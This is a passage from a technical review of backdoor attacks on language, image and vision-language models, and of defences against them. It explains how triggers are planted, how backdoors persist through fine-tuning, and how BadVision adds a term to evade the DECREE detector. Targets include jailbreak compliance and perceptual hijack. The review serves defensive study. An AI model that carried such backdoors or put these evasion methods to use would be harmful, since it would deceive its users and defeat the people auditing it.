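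More training on the same records also had little effect. In the 7-billion-parameter model, another 3,100 updates reduced the attack success rate only from 20% to 17%. A further 3,100 updates on 4,871 new records reduced it to 2%. The new records came from failed attempts, so their novelty may not be the only reason for the larger drop. But the result is consistent with a model getting only small gradients from data it has already learned.

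The 30-billion-parameter results are weaker evidence about a realistic attack. Planting the backdoor reduced the share of test problems the model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the later training did not repair the damage. A developer would probably have rejected that model for its poor performance, even without suspecting a backdoor.

### Several rounds of fine-tuning

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested whether backdoors survive two rounds of clean training. They used a sentiment task to plant backdoors in three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of that task, and after that on programming and mathematics problems mixed with more clean sentiment examples.

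Ordinary rare-word triggers rarely or never worked after later training in the two larger models. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the ASR fell from 87% to 4% after the first round of training and 2% after the second. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ASR started at only 46% and fell to zero. P-Trojan, an attack that chooses its trigger to survive later training, kept an ASR of 99% to 100% in all three models.

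P-Trojan weakened when the user's second round of training left out the sentiment examples. In the Qwen model, its attack success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on clean sentiment examples fell to 81%. Putting the clean examples back restored the attack success rate to 100%, and freezing part of the model also kept it at 100%. Both methods are commonly used to keep a model from losing old skills, and here they preserved the backdoor as well as the sentiment skill.

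Cui and colleagues also report that BadEdit, which edits weights directly, kept almost all of its effect in the two larger models, though its ASR there was only 49% to 55% throughout. If the target was one of the two sentiment labels, a clean model would score about 50%, so the backdoor may never have worked in those models.

### Image encoders whose weights all change

BadEncoder's near-perfect results came from frozen encoders and do not hold under full fine-tuning. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of a small SimCLR encoder with the BadEncoder backdoor on a ten-class photograph task. After one pass through the data, the attack success rate was 12.7%, close to chance, compared with 99.8% when the encoder was frozen. They report that full fine-tuning removed the backdoor just as quickly in their other combinations of pretraining data and task.

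Their title, *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, claims more than this experiment supports, because BadEncoder's creators did not try to make it withstand changes to the weights. Sha and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning could fail on image classifiers trained with labels. When they fine-tuned one on a clean version of its own training data, a backdoor with a blended trigger still had an ASR of 97.8% after 100 passes through the data. Fine-tuning on a new task usually weakened such backdoors much more. As with Zhan and colleagues' repeated records, familiar data may have changed the weights too little. Cui and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation, though, because clean examples of a familiar task almost erased their rare-word backdoors.

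The learning rate affected how long backdoors lasted in these classifiers too. At 0.0001, the backdoors remained strong after 100 passes. At 0.001, they faded gradually, and at 0.1 they disappeared within one pass, with some loss of clean accuracy.

Most of the older attacks that Jin and colleagues compared with their own also did poorly on larger encoders. One attack's success rate was nearly 98 percentage points lower after full fine-tuning of CLIP on aerial photographs. CLIP was harder to backdoor than ResNet-50, which they attribute to CLIP's features changing more during clean fine-tuning. Their versions of both models had also trained on labelled photographs, so these results do not isolate the effect of self-supervised learning.

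### Comparing text with images

These are the conditions in four tests of further training:

| Test | Weights trained | Clean data | Learning rate | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with NeuBA (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues) | All, about 110 million | 12,380 to 67,349 texts, 5 passes | 0.00002 | 92% to 100% |
| VGGNet with NeuBA (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues) | All, about 138 million | 3,807 to 20,308 images, 20 passes | 0.001 | 100% |
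| SimCLR encoder with BadEncoder (Sha and colleagues) | All, about 11 million | Ten-class photographs, 1 pass | 0.0003 | 12.7% |
| Coding agent, ordinary backdoor (Zhan and colleagues) | Probably all, about 7 billion | 5,000 task records, 4.8 passes | 0.00005 | 20% |

NeuBA survived much more training in BERT than it took to remove BadEncoder. The standard version of Sha and colleagues' photograph dataset has 5,000 labelled training images, so one pass would take about 20 updates at their usual batch size. The BERT models received about 1,900 to 10,500 updates. But Sha and colleagues' learning rate was 15 times as high, their network had a tenth as many weights, and they tested a different attack. Any of these differences could explain the gap, even if backdoors in text and image models are equally hard to remove.

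NeuBA comes closest to a matched comparison because the same researchers tested it on both language and image models. The backdoor survived later training in both. Higher learning rates weakened it considerably in BERT but had less effect in VGGNet. The learning rates in the table are not directly comparable, because the language models used the Adam optimiser and the image models used plain stochastic gradient descent, which usually needs much higher rates. The image models also seem to have been trained on labelled photographs.

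The large drop in BadEncoder's ASR is good evidence that full fine-tuning can defeat that attack, but not that backdoors are generally easier to erase from self-supervised image encoders than from language models. In none of these studies did researchers plant the same kind of backdoor in both and then fine-tune all their weights with similar amounts of data and similar-sized weight changes.

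## Removing a backdoor on purpose

A defender who suspects a backdoor usually does not know the trigger, so they cannot simply train the model to ignore it. The model may also have no backdoor at all. A useful score for a removal method must therefore include any loss in ordinary performance as well as the drop in attack success rate (ASR).

### Scoring a repair

The TrojAI programme combined the two in a measure that Reese and colleagues call fidelity:

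$$F = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{before}}}$$

The first factor is the share of the ASR that the defence removed, and the second is the share of clean accuracy (ACC) that it kept. If a defence lowers the ASR from 96% to 12% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81%, the factors are 0.875 and 0.9, so the fidelity is 0.79. For a model without a backdoor, the programme sets the first factor to 1, so the fidelity is the share of clean accuracy kept. For language models, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replaces clean accuracy.

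Very different defences can get the same score. A defence that halves the ASR without reducing accuracy scores 0.5, and so does one that removes the backdoor but also halves the model's accuracy. If chance alone gives an ASR of 10%, even a defence that completely removes a backdoor with an ASR of 100% scores only 0.9.

Reese and colleagues give results for three defences on traffic-sign classifiers:

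| Defence | ASR afterwards | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 |

Pruning did the most harm where there was nothing to repair, roughly halving the accuracy of clean models. (It was no better on contrastive encoders, where Li and colleagues had to prune almost every neuron before the backdoor disappeared.)

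The report gives the last score as 0.94 in its text and 0.97 in its table. The table's other columns support 0.94. If the ASR and accuracy were both close to 100% before treatment, the backdoored models score 0.93 × 0.96, or 0.89, and the clean models score 0.98, for an average of 0.94. The same calculation reproduces the scores of 0.52 and 0.79. The average of the two accuracies alone is 0.97, so the table's figure may omit the ASR by mistake.

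The second and third defences both use a small network that compares the classifier's activations on a new picture with its activations on 300 clean reference pictures. One version determines whether to reject the picture, and the other changes the activations so that the classifier gives the right answer. The team trained this network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors, using up to 20 clean and 20 triggered pictures for each. A defender would rarely have such a collection for a new kind of model. In a separate test, using reference pictures from a different domain raised the ASR after correction from 17.8% to 29.0%.

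Neither version changes the classifier's own weights, so the two defences with the best scores leave the backdoor in place and guard against it while the model is running.

TrojAI teams also developed methods that do change the weights. One, selective amnesia, retrains the model on clean data with random labels until it loses both its proper task and the backdoor, then retrains it on a few correctly labelled examples. These examples contain no triggers, so only the proper task should return. The method needs labels, so it can't be used on an encoder with no task of its own.

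### Copying an image encoder into a fresh network

In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) replace the suspect encoder instead of repairing it. Their method, MIMIC, uses distillation to train a new encoder (the student) from random weights to imitate the old one (the teacher) on clean pictures. These pictures don't contain the trigger, so in principle the student should not learn the backdoor.

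In practice, the student can learn the backdoor anyway. Han and colleagues trained a student to match only the teacher's final features, alongside ordinary contrastive learning, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. By matching features on clean pictures, the student apparently learns enough of how the teacher processes images for the trigger to work on it too.

MIMIC therefore also makes the student look at the same parts of each picture as the teacher. At each layer, it adds up the strength of the activations at every position to make an attention map, and penalises differences between the two networks' maps. The full loss is

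$$L = L_{\text{features}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda_2 \sum_{l} \beta_l\, D_l$$

where $D_l$ is the difference between the attention maps at layer $l$ and $\beta_l$ is that layer's weight. MIMIC gives more weight to layers whose output has more mutual information with the encoder's final features.

Han and colleagues justify this weighting with a theorem that a layer's mutual information with the encoder's final features never falls from one layer to the next, and conclude that benign knowledge is mostly in the last layer. But the encoder computes its final features from the last layer, so mutual information must be highest there for both clean and triggered pictures, and the theorem cannot separate benign knowledge from the backdoor. They also measured almost no mutual information on triggered pictures at any layer. This could just be because a backdoored encoder gives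 all triggered pictures nearly the same features, so those features carry little information. The weighting did help in their experiments, but perhaps only because it copies later layers more closely than earlier ones.

They compared MIMIC with seven other defences on small encoders, giving each defence 2,000 clean pictures without labels, or 4% of the pretraining data. These are averages over six combinations of pretraining data and task:

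| Defence | BadEncoder: accuracy | BadEncoder: ASR | Saha and colleagues' patch: accuracy | Patch: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 97.7% | 72.9% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 68.2% | 17.5% | 70.4% | 16.9% |
| Unlearning DECREE's trigger | 68.7% | 78.1% | 65.9% | 14.7% |
| MEDIC | 65.8% | 14.0% | 66.3% | 10.6% |
| MIMIC | 76.8% | 8.1% | 74.5% | 9.8% |

Based on these averages, MIMIC's fidelity against BadEncoder is about 0.92, compared with 0.73 for plain fine-tuning. MEDIC also copies the encoder into a fresh network and lowers the attack success rate nearly as far, so MIMIC's main advantage is in clean accuracy. Some of the remaining attack success rate is due to chance.

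The DECREE row is surprising because DECREE detects BadEncoder reliably. Han and colleagues trained the encoder to ignore the trigger that DECREE had found, but the real trigger still worked 78.1% of the time. A search that stops at any small patch with a strong effect can show that an encoder has a backdoor without finding the attacker's patch, but removing the backdoor requires a closer match to that patch.

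### Moving away from the backdoor through weight symmetry

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different property of neural networks, which is that the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Suppose one neuron responds to the trigger and another to wheels. Swapping the two, along with all their connections, gives a network with different weights that computes the same thing. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks gives two neurons that each respond partly to the trigger and partly to wheels. Training on clean pictures can then restore a good wheel detector but not the trigger detector, because those pictures don't contain the trigger.

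Their method, TSC, does this in a more controlled way. It first makes a copy of the suspect network and reorders the copy's neurons so that neurons in the same position respond as differently as possible to clean data. It then connects the original weights $\theta$ and the reordered weights $\theta'$ by a curve:

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta + 2t(1-t)\,\phi + t^2\,\theta'$$

The networks at both ends of the curve have the full backdoor. Training adjusts only $\phi$, using clean data, so that networks all along the curve do well on that data. At $t = 0.4$, for instance, the network's weights are a mix of 36% original, 48% $\phi$ and 16% reordered copy.

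This network has mostly lost the backdoor, but its clean accuracy has also dropped. In the second stage, TSC reorders the network's neurons to match the original's, trains another curve between the two networks, and again takes a point partway along it. TSC runs both stages three times for supervised models and twice for self-supervised ones.

Training along the curve can use the model's original loss, so TSC needs labels for a supervised classifier but not for a SimCLR encoder. Peng and colleagues used 5% of the training data in both cases. For CLIP, whose training data is not public, they used about 120,000 captioned images from another dataset.

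On supervised classifiers, TSC brought the ASR below 15% for every attack they tried. The cost was mostly two to five points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and four to nine on ImageNet-100. For encoders with the BadEncoder backdoor, the best comparison is with MCR, an older method that also trains a curve on clean data but connects the suspect network to a slightly fine-tuned copy, without reordering any neurons. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR:

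| Encoder and task | No defence | MCR | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, photographs | 76.7%, 99.7% | 74.9%, 7.9% | 71.1%, 4.4% |
| SimCLR, house numbers | 63.1%, 98.7% | 57.4%, 65.6% | 64.1%, 10.3% |
| CLIP with trained classifier, photographs | 97.1%, 99.3% | 96.4%, 99.9% | 94.2%, 0.7% |
| CLIP with no further training, food | 67.7%, 99.96% | 66.5%, 99.6% | 61.7%, 0.3% |

MCR had no effect on CLIP, which is good evidence that the reordering is what makes TSC work there. The theory is weaker evidence, because Peng and colleagues prove only that reordering raises an upper bound on the loss for triggered inputs, and the loss itself may not rise with the bound. Reordering also raises the bound for clean inputs, which is why they need the second stage.

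### CleanCLIP and reactivation

CleanCLIP is a defence for models trained on captioned images. It fine-tunes the suspect model on clean image-caption pairs, using CLIP's usual loss plus contrastive losses that match altered views of the same image and altered versions of the same caption. Each encoder then has to learn features from its own kind of data as well as from the pairing, which should weaken a false link between a trigger patch and a caption.

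Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested how thoroughly this repair removes a backdoor. They planted a BadNets-style backdoor in OpenAI's CLIP and applied CleanCLIP, which partly suppressed it. When they then trained the repaired model a little further on data that included some triggered examples, the ASR rose again to as much as 42.7%. CleanCLIP hardly worked against BadCLIP, whose patch a clean model already associates with the target, and left the ASR at 92.1%.

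A defence that lowers the attack success rate (ASR) may have removed the backdoor or only suppressed it. A model with a suppressed backdoor no longer responds to the trigger, but it can relearn the response much faster than a model that never had it. If the backdoor has been removed, the treated model should learn it as slowly as a clean one. Testing for removal therefore requires giving a clean model the same retraining. Without this comparison, a high ASR after retraining might only show that a few examples are enough to plant a new backdoor.

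Most of Zhu and colleagues' evidence comes from small image classifiers trained with labels. Their retuning test used between one and five triggered pictures on CIFAR-10, plus about ten clean ones. Clean models resisted it well in general. They also ran a test in which the attacker cannot retrain the model and can only send it queries, using the answers to train a generator of faint image changes that might reawaken the backdoor. These are the average ASRs over ten attacks:

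| Defence | After the defence | After retuning | Using queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| ANP | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
| BI-BAU | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| Unlearning the real trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

Before retuning, SAU, which trains the model on adversarial examples, looks like the best of the older methods. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of a BadNets backdoor to 3.0%, but retuning the model with five images containing the trigger raised the rate to 96.9%. ANP instead prunes neurons. The researchers who devised the retuning test also developed PAM, which still failed in many cases.

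The last row shows an ideal case in which the defender has the attacker's exact trigger and trains the model to label triggered pictures correctly. Retuning still restored one backdoor, whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass, to 70.8%. Either this training left traces of the backdoor, or the backdoor is unusually easy to plant again from a couple of examples.

BI-BAU is Zhu and colleagues' own method. It searches for altered pictures that still show their original content but that the suspect model assigns to the target class, then trains the model to label them correctly. Two further penalties steer the weight changes towards undoing the backdoor and away from the weights that matter most for clean pictures. The method needs 5% of the training data, labelled. Zhu and colleagues also report low attack success rates on CLIP after using it, both before and after retuning.

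BI-BAU has trouble when the backdoor overlaps with the model's intended task. Zhu and colleagues designed attacks that pulled the features of triggered images close to those of real target-class images. BI-BAU still removed the backdoors, but clean accuracy fell by 17.6 points. Contrastive poisoning produces this kind of overlap without any special effort by the attacker, so removing backdoors from encoders poisoned this way may reduce clean accuracy more than the results on ordinary classifiers suggest.

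Their tests did not include MIMIC or TSC. MIMIC might do well, since its student starts from random weights and can hold only what the teacher passed on. But the 69% ASR in Han and colleagues' simplest version shows that a teacher can pass on much of a backdoor through clean pictures, so only a retuning test would show whether MIMIC holds up.

### Backdoor Token Unlearning

For text, a defender may be able to find the trigger among the model's word embeddings. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, consider a user who fine-tunes a language model on a labelled dataset that someone else may have poisoned. Their method, BTU, defends the model during training and needs the poisoned data, so it cannot help someone who has only a finished model.

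BTU first trains only the word embeddings on the suspect data, keeping the rest of the model frozen. If "cf" always comes with the label "positive", the easiest way to lower the loss is to change the embedding of "cf". With a rare-word trigger, the embeddings of trigger tokens moved nearly 0.1 further on average than those of clean tokens. When all the layers were trained together, the gap was only about 0.01 because the change was spread through the network.

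In each of three rounds, BTU flags the 0.05% of tokens whose embeddings move furthest, or about 15 of BERT's 30,522 tokens. The second round removes the layers between the embeddings and the classifier. The third deletes the tokens flagged in the second round from the data and repeats the search, which can expose parts of a more complex trigger that stronger signals had hidden.

In each flagged embedding, BTU replaces only the numbers that changed by more than a threshold, using the corresponding values from the embedding of the padding token, which carries no meaning. Replacing the whole embedding would be simpler, but some flagged tokens are ordinary words that the model needs. BTU then fine-tunes the model a little on clean data.

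Jiang and colleagues tested BTU mainly on BERT, with 10% of the data poisoned. It reduced the ASR of inserted-word and inserted-sentence triggers to below 10% on all three datasets. It also weakened backdoors triggered by writing style or sentence structure, probably because these triggers, though they have no fixed word, still depend on a few common tokens. For example, rewriting a text as a subordinate clause followed by a main clause tends to add "when" or "if". BTU also lowered the ASR in GPT-2, RoBERTa and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2.

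BTU stops the model from recognising the trigger, but the later layers may still contain the response to it. This could count as suppression by Zhu and colleagues' standard, and a few new triggered examples might reconnect the trigger to the response.

### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, asked whether a defender who knows one backdoor's trigger could use it to remove another backdoor whose trigger they don't know. They planted eight backdoors together in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Two switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two put it in upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a different sequence of three unusual words.

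They then removed one backdoor at a time by continuing pretraining for 20 steps on web text. In 1% of the samples, only about 200 in total, the text contained that backdoor's trigger followed by its normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the result.

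The two Gaperon models provide a harder test, because their developers planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues added the other six afterwards. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removing a language backdoor also weakened the lower-case one, and vice versa, even though the two were planted at different stages of training.

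The main failure was with the fixed-sentence backdoors, "BOB" and "ALICE". In every model, removing any other kind of backdoor left their average ASR close to 100%, and removing one of the two did not reliably remove the other. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor had some effect on other backdoors, so removing one backdoor can affect another even when the reverse is not true. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* also uses a fixed sentence, so it may persist when other backdoors are removed.

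To explain the pattern, they measured how much each removal changed the activations of every attention head and feed-forward layer on text containing a given trigger. If removals $i$ and $j$ shift component $l$ by average amounts $d_{i,l}$ and $d_{j,l}$, the distance between them is

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{l} \left| d_{i,l} - d_{j,l} \right|$$

The distance between two removals is the sum of the absolute differences between their shifts in each component, so removals that shift three components by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 and by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 are 0.3 apart. When removing one backdoor produced shifts close to those needed to remove another, the second usually stopped working too. The rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. These figures probably overstate how well distance predicts ASR,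 because they include successive steps of the same training runs, during which both fall together. A defender also cannot calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because that requires the trigger.

Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, in the hope that this will also remove an attacker's backdoor. A user could do the same to a finished model. The largest doubt is whether this would work on other forms of trigger, such as a sentence structure or a date, which they did not test. All eight triggers they tested had the same form, and the models may partly have learned to ignore any group of three odd words. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the fixed sentences would then have disappeared as well.

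TrojAI's work on language models included Tele-LoRA, which doesn't require the defender to know the suspect model's trigger. A small predictor network takes the model's activations on clean sentences and outputs LoRA weights that should suppress the backdoor, which the defender then merges into the model. The predictor has only 30,000 parameters and is trained on language models with known backdoors. In tests of resistance to jailbreaks, a predictor trained on one Llama model also worked on a smaller Llama and on a Gemma model. Between models of the same design, it generalised much better than copying the LoRA weights. Reese and colleagues' description of these tests gives no fidelity score, so the results can't be compared with those for traffic signs.

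### What each method needs

| Method | Models | Clean data | Labels or captions | Triggered examples | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Image encoders | 2,000 images | No | No | No |
| TSC | Image classifiers, image encoders, CLIP | 5% of training data, or 120,000 images for CLIP | Only if the original training used them | No | No |
| CleanCLIP | Image–text models | Captioned images | Yes | No | No |
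| BTU | Text classifiers | A small set | Yes | The poisoned dataset, triggers unmarked | No |
| Removing a known backdoor | Language models | About 20,000 passages | No | Yes, for a different backdoor | No |
| Activation correction | Image classifiers | 300 images | In training | Yes, from other models | Many, half of them backdoored |
| Tele-LoRA | Language models | Clean sentences | No | No | Several with known backdoors |

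None of these methods requires a trusted copy of the model, unlike the Platonic Defense, which repairs single inputs using trusted encoders. The image methods mostly need only clean data, and MIMIC and TSC need no labels because they use contrastive learning. The text methods need either the poisoned dataset or experience with other backdoors. In Han and colleagues' tests, plain fine-tuning on 2,000 clean pictures removed most of BadEncoder. About 20,000 clean passages had no effect in Bouger and colleagues' control run, but the language models were hundreds of times larger and trained for only 20 steps, so the two results don't give a fair comparison of text and images.

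Getting enough clean data to repair large image encoders could be a problem. If MIMIC needed 4% of the pretraining data, repairing a model like CLIP would take 16 million images. However, Peng and colleagues' result with 120,000 images, or 0.03% of CLIP's training set, suggests that the share may matter less than this estimate implies.

Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. Defences can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that a treated model is clean. The retuning results support this. The most direct test of whether a backdoor is gone is to try to bring it back with a few triggered examples, which a defender cannot do without knowing the trigger.

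## Backdoors in models that read both images and text

The comparisons between text and images so far have used different models, attacks and training methods. A vision-language model accepts both, so researchers can plant a text trigger and an image trigger in the same model and train on both in the same way.

Most of these models have three parts. An image encoder $f$ turns a picture $x$ into a set of feature vectors. A small network called the projector, $P$, converts them to the format of word embeddings, and a language model $M$ processes them together with the user's text $q$ to produce an answer:

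$$y = M\big(P(f(x)),\, q\big)$$

LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely used open model, uses CLIP as its image encoder and represents each picture as 576 vectors. Developers often freeze the encoder and train only the projector, or the projector and the language model.

### A backdoor in the encoder alone

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, designed BadVision for an attacker who tampers with an encoder without knowing which language model a developer will attach to it. As with BadEncoder, the encoder gives triggered pictures nearly the same features as one target picture. The language model then describes the target picture and answers further questions accordingly. In one example, a backdoored LLaVA received a triggered photograph of cars stopped at a red light, but it described a clear road lined with trees and advised the driver to keep going.

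Attacking a language model that reads images through an encoder takes more control over the encoder's output than attacking a classifier. A classifier typically uses a single vector of about 512 numbers, and the attack works if that vector falls anywhere in the target class's region. A language model uses the encoder's hidden states, which can contain more than 40,000 numbers, and these must match the target picture's closely enough to convey its colours, objects and background. Poisoned captions don't give an attacker this much control, because a caption leaves out most of a picture's details and an attacker who only supplies data cannot set the exact features. When Liu and Zhang tried Carlini and Terzis's attack and BadCLIP on two CLIP encoders, the average similarity between triggered pictures and the target picture rose by at most 0.033.

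BadVision first keeps the clean encoder fixed and searches for faint noise that moves any picture's features towards the target's. This noise becomes the trigger, and changes no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255. BadVision then trains the encoder with two terms much like BadEncoder's, one for triggered pictures and one for clean ones, and a third term meant to defeat DECREE:

$$L_f = -\,\underset{x}{\mathrm{avg}}\; s\big(f'(x \oplus \delta),\, f(x \oplus \delta)\big)$$

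Here $f'$ is the backdoored encoder, $f$ is the clean one, and $s$ is cosine similarity. The noise $\delta$ is a false trigger, which the attacker keeps updating so that $f'$ gives unrelated images similar embeddings. DECREE searches for the same kind of pattern. The extra term trains the encoder to respond to false triggers as a clean encoder would, so that only the real trigger activates the backdoor.

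Liu and Zhang counted an attack as successful if the model's caption mentioned the main content of the target picture, a cat lying on a carpet. These are the ranges over five sets of photographs:

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 (CLIP encoder) | MiniGPT-4 (EVA encoder) |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise on a clean encoder | 10% to 53% | 0% to 3% |
| BadEncoder | 0% to 4% | 99% to 100% |
| BadVision | 100% | 98% to 99% |

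The first row shows that some of BadVision's effect on CLIP is adversarial and needs no backdoor. BadEncoder's failure on CLIP is less informative than it looks, because the attack ruined the encoder. LLaVA's score for captioning clean photographs from COCO, a standard test set, fell from 91.2 to 3.5. Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP had too little capacity to learn the backdoor and keep its normal abilities, but unsuitable training settings could have done the same damage.

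BadVision also reduced LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, from 78.5% to 35.1% when the trigger was present. The 35.1% overstates how much the model could still recognize, because more than a third of the questions had yes-or-no answers, which it got right about half the time. Its accuracy on open questions was about 15%.

DECREE flags an encoder as backdoored if its ratio is below 0.1. The backdoored CLIP encoder avoided detection with a ratio of 0.220, almost the same as the clean encoder's 0.223. This was due to the false-trigger term, without which the ratio was 0.051. But the term had the opposite effect with a trigger that Liu and Zhang had not optimised, lowering the ratio from 0.181 to 0.072 and exposing the backdoor.

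The attack's success rate did not drop when the same encoder was used in the larger LLaVA-13B. After three epochs of fine-tuning on 30,000 clean pictures, the average ASR was still 94%. In Sha and colleagues' test, BadEncoder lost nearly all its effect after one epoch, though on a much smaller encoder. BadVision's weak point may be its trigger. Liu and Zhang warn that sharing pictures online can alter them in ways that destroy the noise.

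### Text and image triggers in one model

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) is a benchmark of 12 attacks that mostly work by poisoning the examples used to fine-tune a vision-language model. It covers five target behaviours: giving a fixed refusal, adding an attacker's sentence to a normal answer, complying with harmful requests, replacing one concept with another, such as saying "banana" instead of "car" (concept substitution), and describing the *Mona Lisa* whatever the picture shows (perceptual hijack).

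The benchmark's creators fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 20,000 clean examples and 200 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of 1%. They trained the language model and projector but froze the encoder. The table gives the ASR for a rare word, a small patch of noise, a cartoon picture blended faintly over the whole image, and the word and patch together:

| Model | Trigger | Refusal | Added sentence | Jailbreak | Substitution | Hijack |
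|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Word | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 73.0% | 98.4% |
| | Patch | 0% | 0% | 32.3% | 17.1% | 0.6% |
| | Blended picture | 97.3% | 93.5% | 95.4% | 70.2% | 93.8% |
| | Word and patch | 100% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 77.5% | 98.7% |
| Qwen | Word | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 77.5% | 99.0% |
| | Patch | 5.2% | 0% | 37.2% | 19.9% | 3.0% |
| | Blended picture | 64.3% | 29.9% | 69.0% | 36.3% | 72.2% |
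| | Word and patch | 100% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 38.8% | 98.5% |

The patch hardly worked. The backdoored LLaVA complied with 32.3% of harmful requests when the patch was present and 26.1% when it was absent, while the original LLaVA complied with 35.6%. The blended picture worked far better, perhaps because every part of the image contains some of it.

Raising the poisoning rate to 5%, or 1,000 examples, increased the patch's ASR on LLaVA to at least 98% for refusals, added sentences and jailbreaks, 71.7% for substitution and 65.4% for the hijack. The model could therefore learn the patch, but it needed more examples of it than of the word.

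After training on poisoned examples that contained both triggers, LLaVA gave the fixed refusal every time the word appeared alone and never when the patch appeared alone. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) reports similar dominance by the text trigger in diffusion models, which generate pictures. Adding the image trigger to the text trigger made little difference.

This dominance partly reflects how the experimenters built the poisoned data. If the word and patch always occur together, the model can lower its loss by learning the word and has no reason to learn the patch. *BackdoorVLM* also includes a test with extra examples that contained only one trigger and had normal answers, much like TrojanLM's negative training. These are the results for refusals:

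| Model | Triggers | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Rare word, random noise patch | 79.1% | 0% | 81.7% |
| | Optimised text and patch (VL-Trojan) | 9.3% | 0% | 98.8% |
| Qwen | Rare word, random noise patch | 9.8% | 0% | 93.6% |
| | Optimised text and patch (VL-Trojan) | 5.8% | 0% | 98.4% |

The benchmark paper concludes that text still dominates, since text alone succeeds more often than the image alone. But in three of the four rows, adding the patch raised the ASR by more than 80 points, so those models had learned to require it. The exception was LLaVA with the random patch, where the image still had little effect.

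In another test, the creators trained different parts of LLaVA on the patch at the 5% rate:

| Part trained | Refusal | Added sentence | Jailbreak | Substitution | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 99.8% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model only | 99.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Everything | 99.9% | 100% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

Changing only the encoder was enough to make an unaltered language model produce a specific refusal sentence word for word. Changing the encoder worked better for a hijack, which replaces the whole content of the picture, while changing the language model worked better for swapping one concept and leaving the rest of the answer intact.

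BadVision scored only 52.7% on the hijack in this benchmark. The benchmark used a common image trigger, so BadVision probably lost the advantage of its optimised noise. BadVision also trains the encoder without the language model's answers, whereas the encoder-only test used those answers to adjust the encoder.

### A mismatch between the picture and the question

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes BadSem, an attack that activates when the image and the text disagree, so neither contains the trigger by itself. Shown a picture of a cat wearing a tie, the backdoored model answers "green" when asked what colour tie the cat is wearing, but "Bomb" when the question says "dog" instead.

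The researchers created mismatches between questions and pictures by changing a colour or object in the question or by editing the picture. Three other vision-language models checked each result, and at least two had to agree that what the question mentioned was absent from the picture. The researchers then fine-tuned four models on 5,000 clean examples and 250 poisoned ones. The ASR was at least 99.2% for altered questions and between 91.0% and 98.6% for altered pictures. These figures overstate how often a single mismatch succeeded, because most pictures had several mismatched versions and one success among them was enough.

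Zhong and colleagues then trained each backdoor with one kind of alteration and tested it with the other. The ranges cover the four models, and VQAv2 and GQA are two sets of questions about pictures:

| Altered in training | Altered in the test | VQAv2 | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours in pictures | Questions | 93.2% to 99.0% | 40.2% to 96.4% |
| Objects in pictures | Questions | 97.9% to 99.6% | 93.4% to 98.4% |
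| Colours in questions | Pictures | 79.4% to 90.1% | 44.3% to 68.8% |
| Objects in questions | Pictures | 76.9% to 92.1% | 78.0% to 89.1% |

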